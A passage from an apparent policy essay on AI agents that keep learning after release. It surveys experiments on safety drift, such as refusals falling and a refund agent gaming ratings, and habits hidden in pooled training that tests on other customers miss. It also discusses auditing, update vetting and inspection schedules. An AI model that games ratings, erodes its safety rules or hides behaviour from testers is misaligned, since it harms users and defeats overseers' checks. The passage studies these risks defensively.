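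This could happen when learning is pooled across customers. One customer's system might have a bad habit and use a recognisable layout for its letters, while thousands of other customers supply similar work without the habit. The merged model could then show the habit only on work that looks like that customer's, so tests on other customers' work would miss it. Clarke and colleagues raise a similar possibility for developers who combine several specialised models into one. They suggest removing marks that identify the source of each example, but haven't tested this. The language experiments used two small models, mostly trained with LoRA, and purpose-built data, so it is unclear how often the problem would occur in a commercial fleet.

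### Whether good behaviour survives learning

A learning system can go wrong without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several ways for agents to learn and found that safety declined with each.

The experiment on learning through notes used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through ordinary software problems three times and took notes on strategies that helped. Before this, it refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. When it could see its notes, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references, not rules, raised refusals only to 66.9 percent.

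In another experiment, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds and then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Training the weights produced a slower decline. Small models that practised on coding problems they had invented became less safe over 200 training steps, although the problems contained nothing harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original rate.

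Many of those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated workspace for a personal assistant, with 89 files of a fictional person's emails, finances, travel and health records. Agents based on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna did ordinary tasks, received feedback, and could change their instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched learning off and compared each agent with a copy that had never learned.

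The learning agents completed 47.2 percent of the later tasks, compared with 35.7 percent for their twins. They also broke a safety rule in 43.9 percent of those tasks, while the twins never did. This gap is exaggerated because the researchers searched for tasks where the learner failed and the twin stayed safe. Across every version of the tasks they tried, the learners failed in 32 percent of attempts (1,105 of 3,435) and the twins in 24 percent (833). Tools caused the most trouble. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only when told to, and later used it without telling it to hide them.

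How a developer first trains a model to be safe affects how long that safety training lasts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless instructions. Models that had learned a fixed refusal lost it fastest, and training that covered more of each answer held up better. A provider could use the more durable training on the base model, and every separate learner would benefit.

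None of these experiments pooled several customers' experience, but simple averaging suggests what pooling would do. Call the drift at customer i

dᵢ = g + hᵢ

where g is the part that all customers share and hᵢ is peculiar to one. If the hᵢ are independent and zero on average, then averaging over M customers leaves g unchanged and shrinks the rest by a factor of √M. With 10,000 customers, one agent's odd idea about refunds would almost disappear. The readiness to act that Zhao and colleagues found in all seven models would remain in full. So would the refund habit, if customers everywhere give high ratings to agents who hand out money. Real networks don't simply average, either, and Clarke's experiments show how a peculiar habit could survive by attaching itself to one customer's style.

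Small losses can also accumulate. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that becomes 1 percent less compliant with its safety rules at each update. After 50 updates it retains 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, of its original compliance, though no single update would have caused alarm. A system that updated every night would reach that point in about seven weeks. Measured drift is less regular. In Zhao's experiments, most of the damage came early, with a further decline in runs of more than 800 steps, and no model returned to its starting level.

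### Testing systems that keep changing

Patel argues that most proposals for regulating AI assume a developer trains a model, tests it and then releases it. If the weights change every day, a test done before release soon stops describing the system in use. He wants governments to inspect providers every month or quarter instead, and he thinks it unwise to fix a testing regime in law before anyone knows what the technology will look like. Companies face the same problem with their own documentation. Liu and colleagues regard "loss of certification" as the main drawback of learning after release, ahead of the computing it requires, because every benchmark report, safety review and outside approval refers to one set of weights.

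A merged model is easier to inspect than many separate learners, because the provider can put all its testers on one model and an outside inspector knows which model to examine. But Cursor's shared model could change every five hours, and at that rate a quarterly inspection would cover only one of more than 400 versions. Testers can also miss problems they aren't looking for. After releasing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that the safety tests that could block a release had focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users.

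With separate learners, the provider has thousands of systems to test and may have no right to read the data they learned from. It can still test how they behave. Microsoft automatically checks each customer's tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it, and OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company's checks cover all fine-tuned models. A provider can run such tests with its own questions, without seeing the customer's data. If the systems learned every night, it would have to repeat the tests every night.

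Some checks need the training data. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI auditor that examines the data, the original model and the tuned one, then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. Its more than 1,400 audits included attacks that ordinary screening of the data could not detect. Isolation would keep the provider's staff from doing this by hand, but the auditor is software, so if the customer agreed, it could run inside the customer's boundary and report only the score.

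The same software could vet each update before it takes effect. *DoppelVet* (2026) tested a comparative check on agents that rewrote themselves ten times, with each accepted version producing the next. Vetting cut the share of runs that accepted a harmful update from 47 percent to under 1 percent, and the system still kept about 90 percent of the safe updates. This worked much better than the partial repairs Shao and colleagues achieved after the damage, though ten generations is few for a workplace system.

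There is also a reply to Patel that keeps a place for tests before release. The provider can't test what each customer's system will become, but it can test the learning rule by letting it learn in trial workplaces. Das's experiment is a small model of how to do it: let agents learn from ordinary work, freeze them, and compare them with twins that never learned. The provider could use its own offices, volunteers and simulations, and run them for months before shipping the rule. If the rule causes a serious failure in 1 percent of workplaces, the chance that 300 representative trials reveal at least one is

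1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Such trials would be good at finding the shared part of the drift, g, which could affect every customer at once. They would probably have caught the loss of refusals that Zhao and colleagues measured, since it appeared quickly and in every model. They would be much worse at finding rare failures. A fault that affects one workplace in a thousand has only a 26 percent chance of appearing in 300 trials, but would affect ten of the provider's customers. A fault that depends on a year of unusual work might not appear at all.

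Patel's periodic inspections would still be necessary for those, but they don't have to cover every customer. The same arithmetic applies to a random sample, so inspecting 300 of the 10,000 systems each quarter would probably reveal a problem that had reached 1 percent of them. The provider could inspect hospitals and other customers with dangerous work every quarter. A hospital that stores its own learned content would have to load it into a test session, where the provider could test the system with its own questions without receiving any patient records.
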